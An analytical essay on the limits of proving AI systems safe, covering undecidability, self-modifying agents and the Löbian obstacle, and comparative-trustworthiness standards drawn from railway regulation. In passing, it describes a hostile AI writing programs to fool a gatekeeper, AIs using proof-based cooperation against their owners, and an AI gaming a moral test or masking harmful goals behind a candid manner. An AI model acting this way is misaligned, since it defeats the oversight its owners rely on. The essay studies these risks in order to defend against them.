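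Gumbau Mezquita (2026) argues in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* that undecidability remains a problem even if AI is restricted to finite machines. The paper accepts that someone could in principle check one fixed, finite machine. But a theorem Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 implies that no algorithm can decide whether a safety property holds across all possible finite machines. This is true, but a manufacturer needs a proof only for the machines it sells.

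Gumbau Mezquita wants the wider guarantee because an AGI might turn itself into any of those machines. The paper assumes that an AGI can carry out any computation and modify itself without restriction. It concludes that a safety certificate can last only if the system has stopped changing what it does, and that such a system is no longer general.

One step towards this conclusion is the claim that, under the paper's assumptions, no algorithm can tell whether a system known to be safe will still be safe after its next modification, but the paper's own example contradicts this. In that example, a system is safe if it answers every input, and each modification removes every answer except the one to input 0. Every safe system therefore becomes unsafe at the next step, so an algorithm that always predicts "it will not stay safe" is always right. The paper's main theorem about self-modification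 still holds, but in this example only because it also covers systems not known to be safe. Rice had already proved that no algorithm can decide which of those systems are safe.

A system can also stay safe while it keeps changing. A household robot could learn a new recipe every day for as long as it runs, without any update altering its verified speed controller. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that limiting the permitted changes avoids the theorem, but considers this a sacrifice of the system's capacity to improve itself. The theorem does not measure the size of that sacrifice, which might be trivial or enormous depending on which changes the system needs to make.

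*On Controllability of AI* (2020) raises a more practical objection. It accepts safety researchers' theoretical point that a safe AI need not be an arbitrary program, but argues that the people who build the first AGI may not design it for safety. A leading machine-learning conference may draw more than 10,000 people, while its safety workshop draws perhaps 100. From this, the paper estimates that safety-minded researchers have about a 1 per cent chance of building an early AGI. If they are ten times as productive as everyone else, their chance rises to about 9 per cent, which leaves a 91 per cent chance of an "arbitrary" AI.

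These figures are weak evidence because conference attendance is a poor guide to who will build an AGI. The worry behind them is more reasonable, since developers normally train neural networks to perform well, not to be easy to verify. Omohundro's reply already works for the software around a network, such as a kernel or a filter. For it to work for the network itself, developers would have to build a different kind of network, perhaps a less capable one.

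### What the theorems cost

Pérez-Acle's paper shows most precisely what a checker has to give up. An AI assistant writes programs, and a gatekeeper reads each one and decides whether it may run. The gatekeeper has two rulebooks, one for programs to allow and one for programs to forbid, and every verdict needs evidence that a machine can check in a finite time. Pérez-Acle assumes that the programming language can express any computation, that programs have unlimited time and memory, and that the rules concern only visible behaviour. The paper examines three rules:

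| Rule | Can a rulebook cover every violation? | Can a rulebook cover every program that complies? |
|---|---|---|
| Never open the safe | Yes | No |
| Publish the same report whichever of two secret memos the program receives | No | No |
| Eventually answer every request | No | No |

If a program opens the safe, a record of the run proves the violation, but no record can prove that a program will never open it. For the other two rules, a record may not prove even a violation. A customer who has waited a year may still get an answer tomorrow, and two reports may differ in length only because one version of the program is slower.

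Pérez-Acle also constructs a harmless program that the rulebook fails to approve. The program searches for evidence that the rulebook approves it, and opens the safe if it finds any. A rulebook that never approves a harmful program cannot approve this one, so the search never ends and the safe stays shut. The program is only slightly longer than the code that checks the rulebook's evidence, by about 940 characters in tests with four simple checkers. Rejecting it does no harm, because nobody has any use for it.

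A time limit removes the undecidability but may not save any work. If a program can run for only a million steps, the gatekeeper can check whether it opens the safe by running it in isolation for that long. No gatekeeper can be much faster and still be right about every program, because a program can run the gatekeeper on its own code and then do the opposite of what the gatekeeper predicts. Pérez-Acle wrote programs of this kind against seven fast gatekeepers, with eight time limits, and the gatekeepers were wrong every time. Finite memory doesn't help much either, since a machine with only 100 bits of memory can be in about 10³⁰ states.

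Such programs are rare unless someone writes them on purpose. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million short programs at random and set aside those whose behaviour could not be determined. About 1.6 per cent were unsafe, and running the programs for 128 steps exposed every unsafe one. This result gives little assurance if the programs come from an AI that may be trying to deceive the gatekeeper. A hostile AI can write a program that fools a gatekeeper that must always give a quick verdict, but a gatekeeper that can refuse to decide, and approves only programs that come with a valid proof, would reject that program.

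Gatekeepers can therefore be both safe and useful without judging every program correctly. In Pérez-Acle's formulation, a gatekeeper needs a checkable list that includes every program it must allow and none that it must refuse. It can either allow or refuse programs that fall in neither group. The eBPF verifier in the Linux operating system already works this way. It admits small extensions to the kernel if it can prove them safe and rejects all others, including some that are safe. If the verifier rejects a safe extension, the programmer can rewrite it more simply, and an AI that writes code could easily do this many times.

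Rejecting a program for lack of a proof is a greater loss when the program is an advanced AI that took months to train. The AI may be safe, and its developers may have no simpler version that has been proved safe. A rule that admits only systems proved safe would exclude it along with the dangerous ones, and no checker can exist that separates the two in every case.

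## Proofs about systems that modify themselves

Yudkowsky hoped that a self-improving AI would rewrite itself only in ways it had proved correct. Jürgen Schmidhuber, an AI researcher based in Switzerland, had already designed a machine on this principle.

### The Gödel machine and GOLEM

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program with two parts. One deals with the outside world and can begin as any ordinary learning program. The other searches for proofs. Its axioms describe the hardware, the program's own code, the possible behaviour of the surroundings and a utility function, which is a formula that scores how well the machine does over its lifetime. For example, a robot might gain 3 points whenever a particular signal arrives and lose points whenever it bumps into something.

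The proof searcher looks for code together with a proof that running it now would lead to a higher expected score than leaving the program alone. When it finds such a pair, the machine runs the code, which may replace any part of the program, including the proof searcher.

Schmidhuber proved that these rewrites are the best available, not just improvements. Suppose the searcher has found a rewrite worth 10 points and would find one worth 50 in another hour. Leaving the program alone is worth 50, because the unchanged program would find the better rewrite. If the axioms are true, the machine cannot prove that switching to the first rewrite is better, so it keeps searching.

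This result depends on what the machine can prove. Some useful rewrites may have no proof, because of Gödel's incompleteness theorem, and others have proofs too long to find. Schmidhuber was not troubled by this, because if no proof exists, "humans cannot do much either". But engineers often adopt a change because it did better in tests. A Gödel machine can use test results only if its axioms already specify how past results bear on future ones.

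The design protects the original score even if it is bad. If Hibbard's recogniser of happy faces supplied the points, the machine would make only changes that provably led to more smiles.

The machine also needs correct axioms about its own hardware. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, point out that a real agent is part of the world it acts on, so its model of the world has to fit inside that world and include the agent as a physical object. A robot can modify itself without its proof searcher approving the change, for example by spilling water on its own circuits.

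Goertzel's design, GOLEM, uses probability estimates where Schmidhuber's uses proofs. In *GOLEM* (2014), Goertzel writes that the design can be wrapped around many kinds of AI and relies on a powerful but specialised component to make the estimates. He gives "an informal but careful argument" that such a system may be able to become far more intelligent while keeping its initial goals. In the 2010 IEET essay, he judged that GOLEM, though it needed an impractical amount of computation, was closer to a provably Friendly AI than anything the Singularity Institute had made public.

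Goertzel later looked for a more practical approach. *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution* (Goertzel, 2024) considers giving an AI a goal about its goals, which either keeps them stable or moderates how they change. The second option fits Goertzel's view that human values have always changed without collapsing, but it is a much weaker safety guarantee because small changes allowed in each rewrite can add up to a large change over many rewrites.

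### The Löbian obstacle

A Gödel machine can fairly easily prove that a faster sorting routine gives the same results as the old one. Replacing the proof searcher is harder, because the value of the change depends on every rewrite the new searcher will later accept. In 2013 Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff showed that an AI in this position faces an obstacle from a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955. They called an agent "tiling" if it approves of building agents very similar to itself, with similar goals, so that the design repeats like tiles on a floor. According to *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, the mathematicians Mihaly Barasz and Paul Christiano helped refine the work at MIRI's workshops.

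Suppose a household robot, A, takes an action only if it can prove in a theory T that the action is safe. A has designed a more intelligent successor, B, which follows the same rule with the same theory. Before switching B on, A must prove that doing so is safe.

A cannot simply check each of B's future actions, because if it could work them all out in advance, B would not be more intelligent. *Vingean reflection*, an article on the Alignment Forum, compares this to Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat the world champion in 1997. Its programmers could not predict its moves, but they knew how it searched for them, so they had good reason to believe that it was trying to win. A needs a general argument of the same kind:

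```
1. B does something only if T proves that it is safe.
2. If T proves that something is safe, it is safe.
3. Therefore everything B does is safe.
```

A can establish line 1 by reading B's code. Although A already relies on T for all its own decisions, it would still have to prove line 2 in T, because it acts only on what it can prove there.

Löb's theorem concerns statements of this form. It applies to any theory T that includes basic arithmetic and whose axioms a computer can list. If T proves "if T proves P, then P", then T already proves P. The theorem follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, that no consistent theory of this kind can prove its own consistency:

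1. Suppose that T proves "if T proves P, then P".
2. Add "P is false" to T as a new axiom. The enlarged theory proves "T does not prove P".
3. If T does not prove P, then adding "P is false" to T causes no contradiction. The enlarged theory has therefore proved its own consistency.
4. By Gödel's theorem, the enlarged theory must be inconsistent.
5. "P is false" therefore contradicts T, which means that T proves P.

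Let P be the statement "pouring boiling water on the floor is safe". If T proved line 2 for every action, it would prove line 2 for this one, and by Löb's theorem T would then prove P. The same argument applies to every other action, so a theory strong enough to justify B would justify any action, and A could not sensibly use it.

A could get around this by using a stronger theory than B. Call the original theory T0, and let T1 be T0 with the added assumption that everything T0 proves is true. An agent that uses T1 can prove line 2 about T0, so it can approve a successor that uses T0. That successor cannot approve another one like itself, however. To allow for two rewrites, the robot must begin with T2, which adds the assumption that everything T1 proves is true:

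```
T100 approves T99, T99 approves T98, ..., T1 approves T0
```

Each time the robot rewrites itself, the new version can prove less than the one before. The robot could start at level T1,000,000 and might never run out of levels. But somebody must choose the starting level, and nobody can justify trusting that level using only what can be proved there. Starting above all the numbered levels does not help much, because the first successor would have to use some numbered level, and each later version would have to use a lower one.

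### Partial escapes

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical ways to avoid the countdown. One method adds to the theory a symbol that stands for an unspecified whole number, and each act of trust lowers the number by one. Because the theory does not fix the number, every generation can use the same theory. However, they considered the puzzles behind the obstacle only partly solved, and their version for uncertain environments, the only kind a household robot will meet, was very crude.

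An agent can also trust its successors too much. In January 2015, MIRI's *New report* (2015) announced a paper by Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares on how an agent can reason reliably about successors more intelligent than itself. They reviewed the work on agents that use proofs, including a trap called the procrastination paradox. Suppose that the robot must turn off the gas at some point, with no deadline. It proves that if it waits a minute, its successor will either turn off the gas or leave the job to a successor that will. Waiting therefore seems safe. Every later version reasons in the same way, and the gas stays on forever. Fallenstein and Soares clarified that a solution must permit enough trust for obviously safe rewrites without permitting this endless delay, but they did not find a general solution.

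Another approach replaces proof with probability. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with observing in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. Armstrong did not show that a probabilistic agent would preserve its own design.

An agent that reasons about its own probabilities can also run into paradoxes, for example with the sentence "the probability of this sentence is below 50 per cent". If the agent knows its own probabilities exactly and gives the sentence 30 per cent, it can see that the sentence is true and should raise the figure to 100, but if it gives 70 per cent, it can see that the sentence is false and should lower the figure to 0. In 2013 Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Barasz showed that an agent can avoid the contradiction by giving exactly 50 per cent and knowing its own probability only to within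 an arbitrarily small margin, so that it cannot tell whether the figure is just below 50. The agent's self-knowledge is nearly complete, but no real computer could run the system.

In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues at MIRI published logical induction, a method that a computer could in principle use to assign probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted. For example, it might give a 10 per cent chance that a distant digit of pi is a 7 until it has had time to calculate the digit. The method treats probabilities as market prices and adjusts them so that no trader with an efficient strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

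A logical inductor learns to trust its later beliefs. If it finds out that it will later give a statement a probability of at least 90 per cent, then in the long run it will also give the statement roughly 90 per cent or more. This is a form of the trust that Löb's theorem rules out for an agent that relies on proofs. But the guarantee sets no useful limit on how long the learning takes, and Demski and colleagues note that the early beliefs can be almost anything. It also covers only beliefs, whereas a robot that builds a successor has to trust the successor's decisions.

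### Trusting a successor's decisions

Demski and colleagues count one agent as trusting another if the first would not prefer to modify the second when given the chance. They study agents that follow updateless decision theory. Such an agent chooses the action it would have wanted to commit to before it knew which situation it would face. In principle, it should have little reason to rewrite itself to restrict its later choices.

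A simple version of the theory still has a problem with coordination. Suppose a robot must press a red or a green button. Someone then erases its memory of the choice, tells it that this is the second round and asks it to choose again. It wins $10 if it presses green both times, $5 if it presses red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it believes there is an 80 per cent chance that its other choice is red, then green is worth 0.2 × $10 = $2 and red is worth 0.8 × $5 = $4. It may therefore press red both times and win $5 instead of $10, so it would have a good reason to rewrite itself.

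Demski and colleagues prove that if no such problem arises and several further assumptions hold, the agent never strictly prefers modifying itself to the best action that leaves it unmodified. The agent only has to know that it will use the same decision rule later, not predict what it will do. Deep Blue's programmers had the same kind of abstract trust in their program, since they knew how it chose moves but could not predict each one.

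The other assumptions are demanding. The agent's reward must depend only on what it does, not on how it works inside, so the theorem no longer applies if someone offers to pay the robot for deleting its safety rule. Each modification may change the agent's response to only one situation. The agent must also know how good its future choice will be without knowing what the choice is, which the paper compares to knowing the quality of your next chess move before you have found it. Even an agent that does not strictly prefer to modify itself may be indifferent, and so could still do it.

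*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, an unsigned research note, tries to remove the chess assumption. It allows the agent to misjudge its future choices, as long as the average error shrinks to zero with experience. One version of the argument requires the agent to keep exploring its surroundings. Both features raise safety concerns, because an average error close to zero is compatible with one catastrophic mistake, and exploring can mean trying something dangerous.

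Few people work on these problems. In *Seeking Collaborators*, Demski (2024) knew of nobody else from the earlier group still working on them, and wrote that the results were far from offering practical advice that wasn't already obvious. Demski and colleagues expect even their planned improvements to be "woefully unrealistic".

### Programs that cooperate by proof

Löb's theorem can also create trust. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 5 and the other gets 0. Defecting earns more whatever the other player does, yet two players who defect do worse than two who cooperate.

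Suppose the players are programs that can read each other's code. One could write a program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself, but then a single extra blank line in the other program would prevent cooperation. Researchers connected with MIRI designed a more flexible program called FairBot. It searches for a proof in T that the other program will cooperate with it, cooperates if it finds one, and otherwise defects.

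When two FairBots meet, each seems to be waiting for the other. Löb's theorem settles the matter. Let P be the statement that both cooperate:

1. If T proves P, each program will find a proof that the other cooperates, so both will cooperate and P will be true.
2. T can prove everything in step 1, so T proves "if T proves P, then P".
3. By Löb's theorem, T proves P.
4. Each program therefore finds the proof and cooperates.

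The two programs can have different code, as long as both follow the rule. Against a program that always defects, FairBot finds no proof of cooperation, so it defects and gets 1 point instead of 0. Real programs cannot search forever, but a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length shows that the two programs still cooperate if both search for long enough.

The theorem helps here because the programs need it for only one statement, which their own behaviour then makes true, whereas the robot trying to approve a successor needed it for every statement about safety, including false ones.

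Demski still expects this kind of reasoning to matter, because it might help powerful AIs with different values cooperate instead of fighting. Demski also hopes that a related result called Payor's lemma will make the cooperation more robust. For now, the method works for short programs whose code another program can analyse. Two large neural networks could exchange all their parameters and still be unable to prove how the other would act. Cooperation between AIs also does not necessarily benefit people, since two AIs could use the same method to cooperate against their owners.

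### A weak checker and a strong prover

*Provably Safe Artificial General Intelligence via Interactive Proofs* (Carlson, 2021) proposes a way to check a more intelligent successor without trusting its reasoning. In an interactive proof, a weaker party (the verifier) asks a stronger party (the prover) questions that will very probably expose a false claim.

Carlson's simplest example, taken from a textbook, uses two wallets. The prover says that one is red and the other green, but the verifier is colour-blind and can't tell them apart. She holds them behind her back, swaps them or doesn't, then shows them again and asks which is which. A prover who saw no difference would guess correctly half the time, so the chance of guessing correctly 20 times in a row is about one in a million, and 100 times in a row is 2⁻¹⁰⁰. The verifier can therefore confirm that the colours differ without seeing the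 difference herself.

Interactive proofs also work for hard mathematical problems. The verifier can ask about simpler and simpler versions of a counting problem. If the prover lied about the first answer, it must keep lying to remain consistent, until the verifier reaches a version she can solve herself.

Carlson suggests that people could test the first generation of AGI in this way, the first generation could test the second, and so on. If each test had an error probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰, the total chance of being deceived over a million generations would be less than one in 10²⁴. Each generation would not need a weaker theory than the last, because the verifier relies on her own calculations and random choices, not on the prover's axioms.

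These figures assume a test that an unsafe AI would fail half the time, and nobody has one. Carlson also proposes testing behaviours at random, but like other tests, this would miss rare dangers.

Carlson also proposes assigning a prime number to each step in a robot's decision process and multiplying the numbers along the path to an action. In Carlson's example, the step "Is task ethical?" has the number 31, and one path through it gives 2 × 3 × 3 × 31 = 558. A verifier can check that the product is divisible by 31, which confirms that the robot ran its ethical test but not that the test gave the right answer. Carlson acknowledges that ethical principles cannot currently be described precisely enough, and calls the methods necessary but not sufficient.

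### Whether the obstacle matters in practice

Most AI systems act without first finding a proof. Fallenstein and Soares thought real agents would probably never base their behaviour entirely on proofs. They studied agents that do because they had no better formal model of how a machine could reason about a more intelligent successor.

Demski has lost interest in the approach based on Löb's theorem and thinks it is better to prove safety properties of a system as a whole than to demand a proof that each action is safe. An agent that weighs probabilities does not face the obstacle in its original form. A reader of Demski's post suggested avoiding it another way, by keeping one part of the system fixed while the rest becomes more powerful. This resembles MIRI's 2013 idea of proving only an AI's top control layer correct.

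*A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (Amin, 2026) describes a working example, a tower of interpreters (programs that run other programs) in which each level can be changed while the system is running. Every change must pass a gate that requires a proof, checked by Lean, that existing programs will still give the same results. One accepted change makes a number followed by other numbers mean multiplication, so that (2 3 4) gives 24, while (+ 1 2) still gives 3. The gate rejects a change that would double every result. Each gate's rules can also change, but only through the gate one level up. A language model can propose the changes and write the proofs without being trusted, because Lean checks each proof.

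The Löbian obstacle does not stop this system, because the proofs are about what a change does to programs, and the checker stays the same. The obstacle would return if the system tried to prove that a new checker, at least as strong as Lean, accepts only true statements. The example also shows that a fixed rule can block useful changes. A gate that preserves all existing results would reject the correction of a mistake, since a correction changes a result. Other rules could allow corrections, but somebody would have to specify which changes count as corrections.

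Defenders of the older research reply that an AI can avoid Löb's theorem by approving rewrites that are very likely to be safe, but that errors would then accumulate across rewrites, which proofs were meant to prevent. Demski adds that keeping one part of a learning system fixed may not be enough, because nobody knows how to rule out that training has produced something inside the system with its own views about self-improvement.

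Both sides are right about different tasks. A verified speed controller that no rewrite can alter works even if nobody trusts the reasoning of later versions, so the obstacle does not arise. If engineers want each version to judge what is safe and to pass that judgement on to a more intelligent successor, a fixed controller cannot do this. The available theorems about that kind of trust apply only to idealised agents. A company that trains a new neural network to replace an old one has no comparable theorem about what the new network will value.

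## Comparative trustworthiness as the alternative standard

A company deciding whether to replace one neural network with another has no proof that either is trustworthy, but it still has to choose one or neither. Parents who need a babysitter are in a similar position. They can't prove that any candidate is trustworthy, so they ask which one they have most reason to rely on, and whether they should stay at home instead.

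An alternative to provable trustworthiness starts from cases like these:

1. Nobody has ever proved a person, or a machine with comparable freedom to act, trustworthy outright.
2. Deciding whom or what to rely on means choosing among the available options.
3. What matters is therefore which option deserves more trust.
4. Evidence can settle that.

If the argument is right, AI developers should try to show comparative trustworthiness, meaning that their system is at least as trustworthy as a named alternative for the same task and stakes. The argument has no single author, but philosophers and transport regulators used parts of it well before today's AI systems existed.

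### Judging machines against people

*Why humans can't trust humans*, a 2023 parody, supports the first step. It replaces "AI" with "human" nearly everywhere in an article that called AI too unexplainable and unpredictable to trust. Human brains have trillions of parameters too, people invent reasons for their decisions afterwards, and nobody can look inside a driver's head to see why the car swerved. If opacity alone made an agent untrustworthy, nobody could trust people either. But the original article also argued that people can predict each other because they share human experience, and the parody doesn't refute that. Parents can't inspect a babysitter's neurons, but they know a lot about how people treat children. The first step can be true even if people have better grounds for trusting each other than for trusting a machine.

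In *Robot Ethics*, Blake, Stahl and Fairweather used a human benchmark to argue against the Singularity Institute. They expected an AI with an alien nature to discard any sympathy for humanity that engineers had given it as soon as that sympathy conflicted with its other goals. They proposed building agents with a nature like ours and treating them as equals, so that the agents would have "no more trouble being good than we do". They offered no guarantee and thought nobody should expect one. Their proposal replaces an impossible standard with a familiar but low one, since many people behave badly when they have power over others. It also does not explain how engineers would build a human nature.

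In 2000 the philosophers Colin Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser looked for a test of machine morality that would avoid disputes about ethical theory. They started with Alan Turing's imitation test, restricted to conversations about morality. A machine would pass if questioners could not tell it from a person. To test conduct instead of talk, judges could read pairs of descriptions of real actions, one by a person and one by a machine, with identifying details removed. But a machine that always behaved better than people would be easy to recognise, and so would fail. They therefore proposed a comparative Moral Turing Test, in which the judges say whether one of the two acted less morally. The machine passes if the judges don't rate it below the human.

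Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024), in *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, ran a version of this test with a representative sample of 299 US adults. The participants read moral evaluations by people and by the AI model GPT-4 without knowing the source, and rated GPT-4's more highly. When then asked to guess the source, they did better than chance, possibly because GPT-4's answers seemed superior. Allen and his co-authors had given up on imitation because of this kind of outcome.

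The participants judged written opinions, however, and a dishonest person can write well about honesty. A machine with a harmful goal and a good knowledge of human opinion would have a strong incentive to pass such a test, while an honest machine might fail it by defending an unpopular view. The ratings are good evidence that people would trust GPT-4's moral advice, but much weaker evidence that they should. Judging a machine's actions would help, if some of them came from situations where it could have gained by behaving badly.

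### The terms of the comparison

Trustworthiness always concerns a given task under given conditions, so a comparison has to hold these fixed:

```
A is at least as trustworthy as B
    for task T, under conditions C, with stakes S
```

The comparator, B, is the alternative against which people judge the system. Suppose parents are choosing between a household robot and a teenage babysitter to watch a sleeping child. The conditions matter because the robot may be better on an ordinary evening but useless in a power cut. They also include how many copies of the system are running and who can step in. The stakes specify which losses count and how heavily. The robot may be more trustworthy if only injuries count, but the babysitter may be if the child's fright at waking up beside a machine also counts. A claim that leaves out the system, comparator, conditions or stakes can be true on one reading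 and false on another.

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) applies these terms to an AI system that helps evaluate companies' bids for contracts. The AI replaces one of the two people who used to review each bid. Reviews were inconsistent 3.0 per cent of the time before the change and 2.8 per cent after it. The paper calls the difference, −0.2 percentage points, the marginal risk, and concludes that the new process makes decisions no less reliable.

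The arithmetic is right, but a comparison can be no better than the measure it uses, just as a proof can be no better than its specification. Consistency is a poor substitute for correctness because a human reviewer who copied the AI's verdicts would reduce the inconsistency to zero, however bad the verdicts were.

The paper supports the claim with a statistical check that any difference stays within an acceptable tolerance. Some tolerance is unavoidable, because nobody can show that two rates are exactly equal, but tolerances can accumulate. If each new version of the AI may be up to 0.5 percentage points worse than the one before, ten replacements could raise the inconsistency from 3 to 8 per cent, even though every version passed as "no worse" than its predecessor. To prevent this, the company would have to compare each version with the original process as well as with the version it replaces.

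### Choosing the comparator

Railway engineers have long made comparisons of this kind. A French decree of 2017 requires the overall safety of every new tram or metro system to be at least equal to the existing level or to that of comparable systems already in service. Engineers call this rule GAME, from the French for "globally at least equivalent". STRMTG's *Principe GAME (Globalement au moins équivalent)* (2022), a guide from the state agency that oversees tram and metro safety, explains how to choose what to compare a new system with.

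The comparator must have run for at least two years without an accident or near-accident that revealed a safety defect. It must be similar in function and operating conditions, so engineers compare metros with metros and trams with trams. It must also be acceptably safe itself, because matching an unsafe system doesn't justify opening another. Engineers must also account for any improvement in technical standards since the comparator was built, so that the requirement keeps up with the state of the art.

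The guide also forbids builders from counting any lives a new tram would save by taking people out of their cars, which are more dangerous. Suppose that cars kill 10 people for every billion kilometres that passengers travel, that existing trams kill 1, and that a new tram would kill 3. If all its passengers came from cars, the new tram would save 7 lives per billion kilometres, but it would still fail because existing trams already achieve 1. STRMTG explains that counting such gains would inevitably make future systems less safe. That is a good reason to demand a better tram, but not to keep people in their cars for years while engineers design it.

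Whether an AI system is good enough also depends on what it is compared with. An AI doctor that misses one serious illness in 20 is much better than no doctor, and a village without one would be right to use it. If another AI at the same price misses one in 50, the village should use that instead, and the makers of the first have not done well enough. A developer who can choose the comparison will prefer to compare the system with no doctor. Users need to know how it compares with every option they have, including a doctor who works with an AI.

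Sometimes no suitable comparator exists. STRMTG's *Principe « GAME » Globalement Au Moins Équivalent* (2025), which applies the rule to driverless vehicles on public roads, normally requires a complete system to be compared with another automated system, not a human driver. If there is none, the builders can carry out a dedicated safety study. Even when a comparator exists, they must analyse each route separately because traffic and junctions differ. Regulations and recognised technical standards take priority over comparison where they apply. So the regulator with perhaps the most developed comparative rule treats direct comparison as one of several methods, and that method is least available for the newest systems.

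Université Gustave Eiffel's *System approach to safety* describes work on tools for assessing autonomous trains that rely on AI. These trains must be at least as safe overall as conventional trains, which is a demanding standard because conventional railways are very safe. The standard is much easier to meet when an AI replaces tired people doing a difficult job.

### Copies that fail together

Even with the right comparator, "safer" can mean two different things:

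```
Lower expected loss:
    the average loss from A is no greater than from B

No greater risk at any size:
    for every amount x, the probability of losing x or more
    is no greater with A than with B
```

The second condition implies the first, but not vice versa. The difference matters especially for AI because a company can run the same system in thousands of places.

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 towns, each town has a technician who sets the daily dose of chlorine in the drinking water. Each technician gets it dangerously wrong on one day in 1,000, independently of the others. The towns consider replacing the technicians with 1,000 identical copies of an AI. Because the copies share the same flaw, they all get the dose dangerously wrong on one day in 10,000 and all get it right on the other days. This is a correlated failure, in which many copies fail together for the same reason.

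On an average day, one town has bad water under the technicians. Under the AI, the average is 1,000 × 1/10,000, or 0.1 towns, so the expected number of failures is a tenth as large. The chances of failures of different sizes look very different:

| Towns with bad water on the same day | Probability with technicians | Probability with AI copies |
|---|---|---|
| at least 1 | 63 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 |
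| at least 6 | 1 in 1,700 | 1 in 10,000 |
| at least 7 | 1 in 12,200 | 1 in 10,000 |
| at least 10 | 1 in 9.3 million | 1 in 10,000 |
| all 1,000 | 1 in 10³⁰⁰⁰ | 1 in 10,000 |

The AI is safer than the technicians when the threshold is six or fewer towns with bad water on the same day, and more dangerous when it is seven or more. Over ten years, the chance of at least one day when every town has bad water is about 31 per cent with the AI. With the technicians, the chance of even ten towns having bad water on the same day in that period is about 1 in 2,500.

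The better option depends on how the harm grows as more towns fail. Neighbouring towns can send bottled water and offer hospital beds when one town fails, but not when they have all failed too. On expected loss, the AI remains the better choice unless a failure everywhere is more than 10,000 times as bad as a failure in one town, or ten times as bad as 1,000 separate failures. A day of mild stomach aches probably wouldn't reach that threshold, but a poisoning that overwhelmed every hospital could.

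STRMTG's rule for a similar problem separates collective accidents, such as derailments and fires, from individual ones, such as a tram hitting a pedestrian. Builders may not offset a greater risk of collective accidents with a lower risk of individual ones. If the towns adopted this rule and counted a simultaneous failure as a collective accident, they would have to reject the AI despite its better average. In its guide, STRMTG justifies the rule by the severity of collective accidents and the public's aversion to them, though only the severity bears directly on trustworthiness.

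The example assumes that the technicians fail independently, but real technicians learn from the same textbooks and buy from the same suppliers, so their failures are somewhat correlated. If a misprinted table misled all of them on one day in 5,000, the AI would be safer at every size of failure. Anyone who cites correlated failure as an argument against AI therefore has to measure it in people too.

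The towns could also buy ten different AI systems and run 100 copies of each. If each system failed on one day in 10,000, independently of the others, an average of 0.1 towns a day would still have bad water, but the chance of all 1,000 having it on the same day would fall to 1 in 10⁴⁰. However, at least one group of 100 towns would have bad water about one day in 1,000. The benefit depends on the systems having different flaws. Programmers who work separately make some of the same mistakes, as Butler and Finelli warned in 1993, and AI models that learn from much the same text may also share flaws.

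### When every option is bad

Yudkowsky and Soares no longer ask for proof, but a favourable comparison would not satisfy them either, because in their view even the most trustworthy superintelligence available would kill everyone. They compare the situation to a car heading for a cliff, where finding the best driver among the passengers would not help. If Anyone Builds It argues that developers would grow a superintelligence whose drives relate "only tangentially" to what its operators intended, and that such a project goes wrong by default.

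A comparison that leaves out the option of not building a system misdescribes the choice. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right about the danger, the comparative standard also implies that nobody should build superintelligence now. They then disagree with the people who would go ahead about how dangerous it is, not about which standard to use.

The available options depend on who is choosing. Suppose a careful company's AI would carry a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe, a careless rival's would carry a 20 per cent risk, and only the first AI finished matters. The careful company can truthfully say the world is safer if it wins. But a government that could stop both companies could avoid both risks, so it has no reason to allow the race on the basis of the company's comparison, even if that comparison gives the company a reason to stay in.

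Comparing systems by expected loss allows many small benefits to outweigh a small chance of irreversible loss. A society can learn from a failure and choose again if it recovers, which extinction would make impossible. One could therefore require a new system to carry no greater chance of irreversible loss than the alternative it is compared with, regardless of its other advantages.

Taken strictly, that requirement would rule out almost everything new. The water technicians have practically no chance of causing a permanent catastrophe, so an AI with a one-in-a-trillion chance would fail the test even if it saved thousands of lives a year. Someone therefore has to set a maximum acceptable chance, which is an absolute standard rather than a comparative one. The railway rule has a similar element, since it requires the comparator to be acceptable in itself.

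### What makes people trustworthy

Schneier (2025), in *AI and Trust*, distinguishes interpersonal trust from social trust, which concerns reliability and predictability in society. Social trust lets a customer hand money to a bank clerk even though neither usually knows anything about the other's character. Schneier thinks that people regularly confuse the two kinds of trust, that the corporations controlling AI will take advantage of this, and that governments are responsible for making social trust possible.

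Bank clerks have good records partly because they work under cameras, can move only limited sums, and may go to prison for theft. If one clerk in 10,000 steals in a given year under those conditions, that rate is a poor guide to what the same people would do with secret access to every account. It is therefore a misleading standard for an AI that has such access.

Those who would judge an AI by comparing it with a human in the same job can include the safeguards that apply to the human. A bank, for example, could give an AI a clerk's permissions, record its actions and make its supplier pay for any theft. Some safeguards have no close equivalent for AI, since the threat of prison may not deter a program, but others may work better on a machine. For example, a formally verified operating system kernel like seL4 can enforce a limit on access more reliably than a manager can.

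If an AI's record in low-stakes work is as good as a person's, the comparison would support employing it as a bank clerk, but not putting it in charge of the bank. For both people and machines, such a record is evidence of how they act when little is at stake. People usually gain power in stages, which gives others a chance to see how they use it, and having one body and limited time restricts how much they can control. An AI could acquire control over many institutions at once, so the stakes can rise much faster than its record grows.

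Comparisons between a person and an AI also go wrong if the same evidence means different things for each. Many people become nervous when they lie, and others have a lifetime of practice at noticing. An AI may not show any such sign. Developers train it on human writing and reward it for answers that people approve of, so a warm and candid manner may show only that the training worked. Examinations have the same weakness. In Sifakis's example, passing a driving test reveals more about a person than about an AI.

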